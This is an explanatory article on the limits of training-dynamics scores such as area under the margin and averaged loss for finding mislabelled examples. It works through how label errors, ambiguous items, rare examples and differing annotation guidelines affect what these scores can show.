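# The limits of training-dynamics scores for finding mislabelled examples

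## Labels, training and the search for wrong labels

A labelled dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences or scanned pages, each with a label naming its class. Developers use these datasets to train classifiers, which are programs that predict the class of an example, and then to measure how often the predictions are right. The label an example has in the dataset is its assigned label, whether right or wrong. A label error is an assigned label that is not valid for the example under the task's annotation guidelines, the written instructions on what each class covers. For example, Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022) point out in *Annotation Error Detection* that the city of Durban is labelled "person" in CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text with labels for names.

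Checking every label by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers look for ways to narrow the search. One popular method is to record a model's outputs on each example during training, then inspect the examples whose labels the model was slow to fit. *Learning from Training Dynamics* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines training dynamics as the probabilities that the model gives for every training example at every pass through the data. Recording them takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute those probabilities anyway.

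### Where labels come from

Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, assign many of the labels in large datasets. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared experts, students, crowdworkers and a language model at labelling opinions in text. Experts produced the highest-quality labels, but their limited availability meant they could do only part of the work. Most of the students and crowdworkers had little or no experience of annotation. Some annotators systematically misread the guidelines, and careful design of the annotation screen is unlikely to prevent such errors.

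Other labels don't come from annotators. A program may scrape images from the web and take their labels from the pages where it found them, including any mistakes. The organisers of a shared task on dialects labelled a collection of Arabic tweets by the user's location, so an Egyptian's tweets from Kuwait may be labelled as Kuwaiti Arabic. RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents into types, takes its pages from an archive that became public through litigation against American tobacco companies. Its creators published no definitions of the 16 categories, so Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had to write their own criteria before they could judge the labels. They found that about 10.5% were wrong.

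ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of each class and then asked annotators whether that class was present, according to *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). The annotators only confirmed or rejected one proposed label, as *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) notes, rather than choosing among the 1,000 classes. An annotator asked whether a picture of a dog on a sofa contains a sofa will say yes, so the picture gets a label that is correct but omits the dog.

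A slip of attention mislabels a single example, while a misread guideline or a crude scraping rule produces the same mistake repeatedly. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) suggests that when more than 20% of labels are wrong, the fault probably lies in the guidelines rather than in careless annotators. The difference matters for any detector that relies on training, because classifiers learn from repetition.

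### How a classifier learns

Training runs in epochs, each one pass through the whole training set. For every example, the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the logits for a photograph are 2 for "bird", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

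A loss function measures how badly these probabilities fit the assigned label. The usual one, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the assigned label's probability. The photograph's loss is 0.41 if it is labelled "bird" and 1.41 if it is labelled "dog". After each small batch of examples, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

How much one example changes the parameters depends on the difference between the model's prediction and the label. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, write this difference as p − y, where p is the predicted probability of a class and y is 1 for the assigned label and 0 for every other class. With the label "dog", the photograph above gives 0.67 for "bird" and −0.76 for "dog", so the update strongly lowers the bird score and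 strongly raises the dog score. With the label "bird", the values are −0.33 for "bird" and 0.24 for "dog". When the model already predicts the label well, the update is very small.

*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an image of a bird mislabelled as "dog". Updates from that image push the network towards predicting "dog" for it, while updates from correctly labelled birds push the prediction towards "bird", because what the network learns from them carries over to similar images.

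### Common patterns first, odd labels later

Suppose a dataset holds 100 bird photographs, 90 labelled "bird" and 10 labelled "dog", and the model starts by giving each class a probability of 0.5. Each photograph then pulls the model toward its label with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 45 toward "bird" and 5 toward "dog". The probability of "bird" therefore rises for all 100 photographs, including the 10 mislabelled ones. When it reaches 0.9, the 90 right labels pull with 0.1 each and the 10 wrong ones with 0.9 each, so both totals are 9. A model that could use only the features birds share would stop there. A large network can also use details unique to a single photograph, and through those details each wrong label still pulls nine times as hard as a right one. Over the following epochs, the network fits the wrong labels as well, one by one.

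Liu and colleagues proved that both phases occur even in a linear classifier trained by gradient descent to separate two clouds of points. The proof assumes that the clouds are tight enough and that the data have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. Early in training, the classifier predicts the true class for a growing share of the wrongly labelled points, but in the end it memorises every wrong label. The order of the phases therefore does not depend on anything peculiar to deep networks. Liu and colleagues also saw it in a deep network after flipping 40% of the labels at random in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

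In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks after replacing 20% to 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on new, correctly labelled examples peaked before the networks had fitted the training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that standard networks have enough capacity to memorise wrong labels. Several reached zero training error on CIFAR-10 when every image had a random label, though their accuracy on new images was no better than guessing.

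Current pretrained models follow the same pattern, but faster. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) took an image model pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-10 images with human labels, 39.4% of which were wrong. The model's predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels after 2 epochs, but with only 0.6% after 40. Someone who compared only the final model's predictions with the labels would have concluded that almost all the labels were correct.

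All training-dynamics scores rely on this delay. They measure the model before it has memorised everything, or they average over epochs so that early disagreement still counts. For instance, the area under the margin (AUM) averages the gap between the assigned label's logit and the highest other logit, and the confidence used in "data maps" is the mean probability of the assigned label.

The delay is shorter for some errors than for others. Annotators tend to go wrong on misleading or ambiguous images, and *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks memorise such human errors more easily than random ones at the same error rate. Repeated errors are even harder to detect. If 60 of the 100 birds were labelled "dog", the model would learn "dog" as the common pattern and fit the 40 correct labels late. Something similar happens in CoNLL-2003, where the names of sports teams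 are labelled "location" in some sentences and "organisation" in others. Klie and colleagues ran 16 detection methods on that dataset. About three quarters of the errors that fewer than four methods found were inconsistencies, mostly of this kind.

### Ranking, flagging and measuring success

Klie and colleagues divide detectors into scorers and flaggers. A scorer gives each example a number, which ranks the dataset from most to least suspect. A flagger marks each example as either mislabelled or not. Training-dynamics scores produce rankings, so someone has to choose a threshold to turn them into a list of flagged examples, and the list depends on that choice.

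Take ten examples, three of them with wrong labels, which a detector has ranked as follows.

| Position in the ranking | Assigned label | Wrong labels found so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 1 of 3 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | right | 1 of 3 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 3 | wrong | 2 of 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | right | 2 of 3 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 5 | right | 2 of 3 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 6 | wrong | 3 of 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
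| 7 to 10 | right | 3 of 3 | falls to 0.30 |

Suppose the threshold falls after the fourth example. Precision is the share of flagged examples whose labels are wrong, here 2 of 4, or 0.50. Recall is the share of all wrong labels that the detector flagged, here 2 of 3, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.57. Moving the threshold to after the sixth example leaves precision at 0.50 but raises recall to 1 and F1 to 0.67, although the ranking has not changed.

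Average precision measures the quality of the ranking without a threshold. It is the mean of the precision at each position where a wrong label appears, which here is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.72. A perfect ranking scores 1, and in a large dataset a random ranking scores about the fraction of labels that are wrong.

Low precision wastes time and money on checking correct labels, and low recall leaves errors in the dataset. Precision is easy to estimate on real data by checking the flagged examples. Estimating recall requires the total number of wrong labels, which nobody knows for a dataset that still needs cleaning. Klie and colleagues suggest having experts carefully label a subset and estimating recall from that.

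Many papers report another figure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong label as more suspect than a random right one. Klie and colleagues advise against it because it makes detectors look better than they are when errors are rare. For example, in a dataset of 10,000 examples with 100 wrong labels, a detector might catch 90 of the wrong labels and wrongly flag only 5% of the correct ones. Those rates sound excellent, but 85% of the 585 examples it flags have correct labels.

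### What a low score is evidence of

A low AUM or a low confidence means that, for much of the training run, the assigned label conflicted with what the model had learned from the other examples. A wrong label has this effect, but a correct label can have it too when the dataset contains few similar examples. Li and colleagues also trained their model on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with the original labels, all of which they count as correct. After two epochs, the model's predictions differed from 8.8% of those labels. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports the same problem with entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the classes. Entropy stays high for mislabelled images, but it cannot reliably distinguish them from difficult images that are correctly labelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36%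 of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that image classifiers tend to fail on, so most are correct.

A low score is therefore evidence of something, but it is hard to say what, or what else one needs to know before calling the label wrong. This matters in practice because the method is in use. Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Knows Best*, apply it to videos of gallbladder operations and cooking. They train a model on one set of videos, save a copy after every epoch, and average the loss of each frame in other videos over all the copies. On surgical videos in which the researchers had inserted wrong labels, the average reached an AUC of 0.92, against 0.82 for the loss of the final model alone. They use the score to rank frames for review, and they warn that a high average loss "does not prove that an annotation is incorrect", since rare phases of an operation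 and unclear images also raise it.

In *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification*, Mekky, El Zeftawy and colleagues (2026) had native speakers check labels derived from Twitter users' locations. They trained one classifier per country to decide whether a tweet is acceptable in that country's dialect, and recorded how often during training each classifier favoured the assigned label. An Egyptian annotator then judged 80 tweets whose labels the Egyptian classifier had favoured less than 60% of the time. Of the 40 labelled "not acceptable", 39 were labelled wrongly, compared with 20 of the 40 labelled "acceptable". Mekky and colleagues suspect that the much larger number of "not acceptable" tweets in the training data lowered the scores of the tweets labelled "acceptable". One annotator per country is too few to establish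 exact rates, but the difference between the two groups is large, and it could not be seen from the scores alone.

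## How wrong labels differ from hard and ambiguous examples

A low score can mean that an example is mislabelled, ambiguous or hard, and each of these depends on something different. Whether a label is wrong depends on the task's guidelines and the facts, such as what a photograph shows. An example is ambiguous if competent annotators can justify more than one label for it. Whether it is hard depends on the model and its training data. Rewriting the guidelines can therefore make a correct label wrong without changing the model's outputs. Adding 50 similar photographs to the training set can make a hard example easy, but it doesn't affect whether the label is correct.

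### Error, ambiguity and hardness

A sharp photograph of a horse labelled "frog" is an easy image with a wrong label. Any annotator would notice the mistake, and a model would fit the label late. The model may be just as slow to fit a correctly labelled photograph of a truck taken from directly above if the training set has no other picture like it.

Many language examples have more than one valid label. In natural language inference, annotators read a text and a statement, then choose "entailment" if the text makes the statement definitely correct, "contradiction" if it makes it definitely incorrect, and "neutral" otherwise. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) includes an item about some men who go out for a drink. The text describes a blonde woman at the bar as having a fabulous figure, and the statement is that the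 men didn't appreciate her figure. Of 100 annotators, 56 chose "contradiction" and 44 chose "neutral". "Neutral" is reasonable because the narrator admires the woman but never reports what the men thought. None of the 100 chose "entailment", so that label would be an error even though the item is ambiguous.

Some examples have no valid label. If a dataset of handwritten digits contains a photograph of a dog, any digit assigned as its label is wrong, and the only fix is to remove the photograph.

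Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between annotators that are plausible rather than mistaken. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold. The variation may come from an ambiguous example, an uncertain annotator, a genuine difference of opinion, or a question with several correct answers, whereas errors come from things like slips of attention. Plank accepts that a single right answer makes sense for a question like whether an image contains a bird, but it makes much less sense for whether a comment is toxic.

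*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes errors as labels that annotators assign for invalid reasons, such as misunderstanding the instructions. By this definition, a worker who clicks at random makes errors even though some of the resulting labels will be valid. Someone cleaning a dataset cares whether the label is valid, but the annotator's reasons are useful evidence of that, which is why the dataset VariErr includes annotators' explanations and other people's judgments of those explanations.

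Annotators' explanations can also show what they disagree about. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, found annotators who explained their choices in similar ways but chose different labels. In one case, both annotators noticed that the text did not mention something in the statement, but one called this "neutral" and the other "contradiction". They seem to have understood the text the same way but disagreed about what the labels mean. A sentence in the guidelines could settle which of them is right.

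### What a hundred labels look like

Most datasets keep only one label per example, often the majority choice of a few annotators, so users can't see how the answers were distributed. To measure the distribution, Nie and colleagues built ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. They took 3,113 of the items from SNLI and MNLI, two standard inference datasets, choosing only those on which no more than three of the five original annotators had agreed. Four of these items, shortened, show how different the distributions can be.

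| Text | Statement | Original five labels | 100 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person glides at sunrise with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 93 neutral, 7 entailment |
| Some men go to a bar where there is a woman with a fabulous figure | The men didn't appreciate her figure | 3 contradiction, 2 neutral | 56 contradiction, 44 neutral |
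| Adrin's hands are cocking a pair of pistols | Adrin is preparing to fire | 3 neutral, 2 entailment | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |

Some of the minority labels are probably slips. Nie and colleagues tried to limit these by making every worker pass a test of five easy items, which 39.9% of them failed on the SNLI and MNLI task. About one in ten of the later items was a check with an agreed answer, and workers who got too many wrong could not continue. Average accuracy on the checks settled at around 92%, so about eight labels in 100 would still be wrong on an item with one obvious answer. Slips alone could explain the seven votes for "entailment" in the headphones item, but not the 44 votes for "neutral" in the bar item.

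The distributions are also repeatable. Nie and colleagues had a separate group of workers label 200 items from each of their three sources, again 100 times each. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the old and new distributions, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was only 0.04 to 0.07. The best language models they tested were at least 0.21 from the human distributions. Random slips could not produce such stable differences between items, but a shared misreading of the instructions could, so a label that a large minority consistently chooses may still be invalid.

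Five labels are often too few to find the majority view. In ChaosNLI, the most common new label differed from the old majority label for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These items were chosen for low agreement, and the changed labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. A changed majority does not always mean that the old label was an error. For example, someone wearing headphones is probably listening to music, so the choice between "entailment" and "neutral" depends on how strictly one reads "definitely correct".

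An item's wording is a poor guide to whether annotators will disagree about it. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested whether logical words such as "not", "most" and "only" account for the disagreement in ChaosNLI. These words explained only a few percent of the differences between items. One item with no such words pairs a text saying that tourist information offices can be very helpful with a statement that some are very unhelpful. Annotators gave it 25 labels for "entailment", 49 for "neutral" and 26 for "contradiction".

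Annotators can also disagree about a photograph because it is too small to show much detail. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgments of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, about 51 for each image. Each participant sorted 200 images into the ten classes, with an obvious image every 20 trials as an attention check. Much of the variation in the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, comes from the size of the images, which are only 32 by 32 pixels, since people seldom disagree about sharp photographs of clearly distinct classes.

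Suppose 30 people call one of these blurred animals a cat and 20 call it a dog. The animal was one or the other, so one of the labels is wrong, but the pixels may not contain enough information to tell which. A sharper copy of the picture would resolve this, whereas a closer look at the wording would not settle the item about the men at the bar, because both readings fit the text. The votes on the two items are split in much the same way, so the counts alone are not enough to tell whether information is missing or several answers are valid.

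Ambiguous examples also tend to be hard for models. Nie and colleagues trained language models on more than 900,000 inference items and compared their predictions with the majority labels in ChaosNLI. Accuracy fell from about 0.9 on the items with the most human agreement to about 0.5 on those with the least. They tested trained models on new items rather than recording training dynamics, but a model that cannot predict the majority label for such items is also likely to be slow to learn many of their assigned labels.

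### A formal taxonomy of hardness

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) defines three types of difficult example using two probability distributions. P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y|X) gives the probability of each label for a given input. The paper's term "hardness" covers both wrong labels and correctly labelled examples that are difficult for a model.

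Mislabelling replaces the true label and leaves the input alone, so P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. Seedat and colleagues distinguish three patterns:

- In uniform mislabelling, every wrong label is equally likely. With ten classes, each of the nine wrong labels has a probability of 1/9 when an error occurs.
- In asymmetric mislabelling, the probabilities depend on the true class. A car might become a "truck" more often than a "dog".
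- In instance-dependent mislabelling, they also depend on the individual input. A boxy car might become a "truck" more often than a sports car.

The other two types change the input but keep the label, so P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. An out-of-distribution example lies outside the support of P(X), the set of inputs the original data source could produce. A heavily pixelated image may lie just outside it, while an image of a dog in a dataset of digits lies far outside. An atypical example, such as an object seen from an unusual angle, is rare but inside the support. Seedat and colleagues suggest that out-of-distribution examples may be candidates for removal, whereas atypical ones are valid and may be a reason to collect more like them.

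The definitions are hard to apply to data of unknown origin. Nobody observes the support of P(X), so a single overhead photograph of a truck could be a rare sample from the original source or a sample from a different one. The taxonomy also treats an image of a dog labelled "3" as out-of-distribution rather than mislabelled, because only the input changed, even though "3" is an invalid label for a dog under the guidelines for a digit dataset.

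More seriously, the taxonomy has no category for examples with several valid labels. Under its definition, a mislabelled example has one true label, which an incorrect one has replaced. For the men at the bar, the annotators' choices suggest a P(Y|X) of 0.56 for "contradiction" and 0.44 for "neutral". Labelling the item "neutral" does not alter that distribution, and the item need not be rare or come from a different source. It therefore fits none of the three types, though a model may well be slow to learn it. The taxonomy works best for its original purpose, benchmarking 13 scoring methods on examples that the researchers had altered themselves.

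### The same scores under two sets of guidelines

Whether a label is wrong depends on the labelling guidelines, which limits what scores can establish. Suppose two projects download the same 2,000 food photographs from a shop's website, along with the shop's labels, "fruit" and "vegetable". One project is building a recipe app, and under its guidelines tomatoes are vegetables because cooks use them that way. The other is preparing material for botany students, and under its guidelines any seed-bearing part of a plant is a fruit. Both train the same network in the same way, with the same random seed.

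| Photographs | Assigned label | Likely score | Recipe guidelines | Botany guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 apples and pears | fruit | high | right | right |
| 1,000 carrots and cabbages | vegetable | high | right | right |
| 90 tomatoes | vegetable | high | right | wrong |
| 10 tomatoes | fruit | low | wrong | right |

The network learns the common label for tomatoes first, so the ten tomatoes labelled "fruit" receive low scores. If the detector flags those ten, the recipe project gets perfect precision and recall. The botany project gets the same list, but all ten of those labels are correct for its purposes, and the detector misses all 90 of its errors.

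The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A training-dynamics score depends only on the examples, their assigned labels, the model and the training procedure, including its random choices.
2. Whether an assigned label is an error depends on the guidelines as well.
3. Two projects can share everything in the first premise and have different guidelines.
4. The same label can therefore have the same score in both projects and be wrong in only one, so no rule that uses the score alone can give the correct verdict in both.

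The third premise is the easiest to question. Annotators normally read the guidelines before they start, and if the botany project had hired its own annotators, they would have labelled most tomatoes "fruit". The labels would then have carried information about the guidelines, and a low score would have been evidence of an error. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the annotators understood and followed the guidelines, which the score does not measure. But in some datasets, such as RVL-CDIP, the labels existed before the criteria were written.

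The first premise can also fail. A language model that is given the guidelines and asked to judge each label can answer differently for the two projects. Scores from ordinary training cannot differ in this way because they are computed without the guidelines.

### What assumptions about errors can add

People arguably always use a score with some assumption about how errors arise. Assuming that most labels in each class are right, for instance, may make it possible to infer which ones are wrong. In the food dataset, however, this assumption can't distinguish between the two sets of guidelines, because it is true under both. Under the recipe project's guidelines, 1,090 of the 1,100 vegetables and all 900 fruits have the right label. Under the botany project's guidelines, 910 of the 1,000 fruits and all 1,000 vegetables do. To choose between the two, one would have to know that most labels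 are right for tomatoes in particular.

Statisticians study this kind of problem under the name of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if different values of it always lead to different observable data. When it is not, even unlimited data of the same kind cannot determine it. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give an example with two classes, positive and negative. For examples that share the same features, the share with the assigned label "positive" is

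(1 − e₊) × P(truly positive) + e₋ × P(truly negative),

where e₊ is the share of truly positive examples that get the label "negative", and e₋ is the share of truly negative ones that get the label "positive".

If all the examples are truly positive and both error rates are 0.3, the share labelled positive is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The share is the same if 70% of the examples are truly positive, 10% of the positives are mislabelled (e₊ = 0.1) and 23.3% of the negatives are mislabelled (e₋ = 0.233), because 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3 ≈ 0.7. Every "negative" label is wrong in the first case, but about 77% of them are right in the second. Someone who sees only one label per example cannot tell widespread error from a mixture of classes with fewer errors.

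More labels per example can distinguish the two cases. If three annotators label each example independently, all three will choose "positive" 34% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second. Liu, Cheng and Zhang proved that three such labels are necessary and sufficient in general, provided that each class produces a sufficiently distinct pattern of labels. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) drop that condition in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, but their result requires 2C − 1 labels per example for C classes. That is three labels for two classes and 1,999 for the 1,000 classes in WebVision, an image dataset.

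Someone still has to check that the annotators err independently, which they don't if they have misread the same instruction. The results also do not identify which recovered class is which. Even with many labels for each tomato, the data would fit equally well if the tomato were a vegetable that annotators mislabel 10% of the time or a fruit that they mislabel 90% of the time. Assuming that annotators are usually right would rule out the second possibility, which is the true one under the botany guidelines.

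Collecting so many labels is expensive, so Nguyen, Do and Carneiro generate the extra ones from each example's nearest neighbours. They assume that annotators treat similar examples similarly. This assumption is least safe for rare examples, whose nearest neighbours may belong to another class. They also warn that the common practice of treating low-loss examples as correctly labelled can leave out hard examples near the boundary between classes.

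Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024), in *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, assume that most errors follow each annotator's usual pattern of confusion and that a minority depend on the individual example. They show that with only one annotator, a flexible network can fit all the labels perfectly without detecting any of the example-dependent errors. Having several annotators can make those errors detectable. One of their theorems requires, for each class, an annotator who almost never confuses it with another class and an example that almost certainly belongs to it. A second theorem replaces these requirements with a weaker condition on how the examples' class probabilities are spread. Verifying that a real dataset meets the first theorem's conditions would require testing the annotators on examples with known answers.

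Other methods keep a single label per example and make stronger assumptions. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) assumes that the chance of each error depends only on the true class. It also assumes that examples of a class are more likely than examples of any other class to receive that class's label. The botany project meets the second condition but not the first, since the shop mislabelled 90% of the tomatoes and none of the apples. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that even when the first condition holds, the error rates can't be determined without further assumptions about the classes.

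One such assumption is that the dataset contains anchor points. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) defines these as examples that belong to a class with a probability of one or close to one. If someone knows that an example is certainly positive, the share of "negative" labels on examples like it gives the error rate. But the model's confidence can't replace that knowledge. In the botany project, a model could confidently but wrongly identify a typical tomato as an anchor point for "vegetable".

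In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) assume instead that closer examples should have more similar error rates. A user of this method would have to check that closeness in the model's features matches the distinctions in the guidelines, since red apples and tomatoes, for example, look alike but the shop treats them differently.

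In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) measure how informative the assigned labels are about the true ones for each kind of example. They compute the most likely assigned label's lead in probability over each other label, divide each lead by the corresponding lead among the true labels, and keep the smallest ratio. For the tomatoes, this ratio is (0.9 − 0.1) / (1 − 0) = 0.8 under the recipe guidelines and 0 under the botany guidelines. The ratio is always 0 when the most likely assigned label differs from the most likely true label.

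In the worst case, no method that learns from the assigned labels alone can do better than guess on examples with a ratio of zero. If these make up a share ε of the data and there are K classes, guessing adds at least (1 − 1/K)ε to the error of the best possible classifier. Tomatoes make up 5% of the food dataset, which has two classes, so guessing their labels adds at least 2.5 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues call it a strong assumption that no such examples exist, and expect a typical dataset to contain at least some.

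Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, likewise conclude that learning from noisy labels is impossible without strong assumptions about the data or some clean examples, whose labels somebody has already established as correct. In the food dataset, clean examples would take very little work to get, since anyone who looked up tomatoes in the guidelines could settle 100 labels at once.

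## Margin scores and correct examples that look mislabelled

Pleiss and colleagues designed the area under the margin (AUM) for projects that have no examples known to be correctly labelled. It needs only the logits a network produces during training and a small set of examples given deliberately wrong labels, which are used to choose the threshold.

### How AUM works

At each epoch t, the margin of an example x with the assigned label y is

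M_t(x, y) = z_y(x) − (the highest z_i(x) for any other class i),

where z_i(x) is the logit for class i at that epoch. Take the photograph with logits of 2 for "bird", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". Its margin is 1 if the label is "bird", −1 if it is "dog" and −2 if it is "cat". A positive margin means that the network predicts the assigned label. The margin is also the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so at −1 the network considers "bird" about 2.7 times as probable as "dog".

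The AUM is the mean of these margins over the T epochs of training:

AUM(x, y) = (M_1 + M_2 + … + M_T) / T.

A bird labelled "dog" should have a low AUM because its updates compete with those from far more numerous, correctly labelled birds. Pleiss and colleagues plotted the average logits of 50 such birds from CIFAR-10, after giving 40% of the dataset wrong labels. The "bird" logit stayed far above the "dog" logit for most of training, which made the AUM very negative. For correctly labelled dogs that the network found hard, the "dog" logit eventually became the largest, and the AUM was positive but smaller than for easy dogs.

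The average matters because an example's margin fluctuates during training. When Pleiss and colleagues followed one correctly labelled image and one mislabelled image, the two margins crossed several times, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs.

The stopping point for recording also matters, because the margin turns positive once the network has memorised the wrong label. Pleiss and colleagues therefore stop before they first lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. For their 32-layer network on CIFAR, that means 150 epochs instead of the usual 300.

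### Choosing a threshold with a fake class

AUM values have no fixed scale. With 40% wrong labels, they ran from about −4 to 2 on CIFAR-10 and from about −7 to 5 on CIFAR-100. To find a threshold for each dataset, Pleiss and colleagues add examples that they know to be mislabelled:

1. From N examples in c classes, they pick N/(c + 1) at random and assign them to a new class that doesn't exist. For 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, that puts about 4,090 in an eleventh class. These are the threshold samples.
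2. They train the network on the whole set, with one extra output for the fake class, and record every AUM.
3. They find the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUMs, the value that 99% of them fall below.
4. They flag every other example whose AUM is no higher than this value.
5. They train a second network with different threshold samples, because the first run cannot judge the labels that it replaced.

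Giving these examples random labels from the existing classes would sometimes correct an error by accident. With a fake class, every label is wrong, and the network can fit these labels only by memorising them. The two shortened runs together take about as much computation as training one network normally.

The 99th percentile is a strict cutoff, so a label can fit better than almost all of the deliberately wrong ones and still be flagged. This raises recall, but it also makes correct labels more likely to be flagged.

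### Two examples with the same AUM

Suppose a network trains for five epochs and produces these margins for four examples.

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | AUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct label | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Plainly wrong label | −4 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −2.8 |
| Rare, correct label | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Wrong but confusable label | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.0 |

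The rare example might be the truck photographed from above. At first the network gives another class a much higher logit, and it learns to label this picture "truck" only by training on the picture itself. The last example might be a cat labelled "dog". Cats and dogs share many features, so the "dog" logit is never far below the "cat" logit.

The truck and the cat both have an AUM of −1.0. A threshold of −0.5 flags both and a threshold of −1.5 flags neither, so no threshold can keep the truck and remove the cat. Their margins change differently during training, but averaging removes that difference. If the cat's margins had also risen from −3 to 1, even the full records of their margins would be the same.

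### When similar examples don't support the right label

AUM works if training on similar examples raises the margins of correctly labelled examples and lowers those of mislabelled ones. A reviewer of the AUM paper asked whether the behaviour in the dog plots holds in general. It doesn't hold for rare examples, which have few similar examples to raise their margins.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured memorisation by comparing how often networks predicted an example's assigned label when that example was in the training set and when it wasn't. If networks correctly label a photograph of a truck in 95% of runs with that photograph and 10% of runs without it, its memorisation value is 0.85. Removing each example in turn would have required millions of runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and 4,000 on subsets of CIFAR-100.

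About 32% of ImageNet examples had memorisation values of at least 0.3. Feldman and Zhang found a mixture of atypical images, outliers and wrong labels among the highly memorised examples. Some of the unusual images were valuable. Accuracy on each of 1,298 test images depended substantially on just one training image, usually one that looked obviously similar. A network can therefore learn about a rare kind of object from a single photograph, even though nothing else in the training set supports its label. Under Feldman's earlier theory, such examples can be statistically indistinguishable from mislabelled ones.

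A whole class can also have too few examples to support its correct labels. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) tested AUM on 100 points, 90 in one class and 10 in the other, after swapping the labels of five points from each. AUM ranked the ten points labelled as the smaller class as the most suspect, although five of those labels were correct. It missed the five points from the smaller class that were mislabelled as the larger one.

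Chibane and colleagues found the same tendency in text messages, about 90% of which were legitimate, that had been labelled by keyword rules. The five messages AUM ranked as most suspect were all labelled "spam", and three of those labels were correct. They then calibrated the classifier, which means adjusting its probabilities on separate data until they match how often each class is correct. After calibration, the two most suspect messages were advertisements for phones, which the rules had mislabelled as legitimate. Across 19 datasets, calibrated detectors no longer removed examples from small classes disproportionately.

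Calibration adjusts scores by class without removing the cause of the problem. It can raise the scores of a small class as a whole, but it can't be used to identify an unusual truck among thousands of ordinary ones. Because calibration requires probabilities, Chibane and colleagues computed their margins from those instead of logits.

Two sentences can look almost the same but need different labels. Talukdar, Dagar and colleagues (2021) applied AUM to CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, in *Training Dynamic based data filtering may not work for NLP datasets*. In one group of similar sentences, "The boy's playing the piano loudly drove everyone crazy" is grammatical and had an AUM of 0.52. Another sentence, containing "the boy's playing which loudly drove everyone crazy", is correctly labelled ungrammatical but had an AUM of −0.33. The network seemed to rely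 on shared words, so training on the grammatical sentences pushed it away from the correct label for the ungrammatical one.

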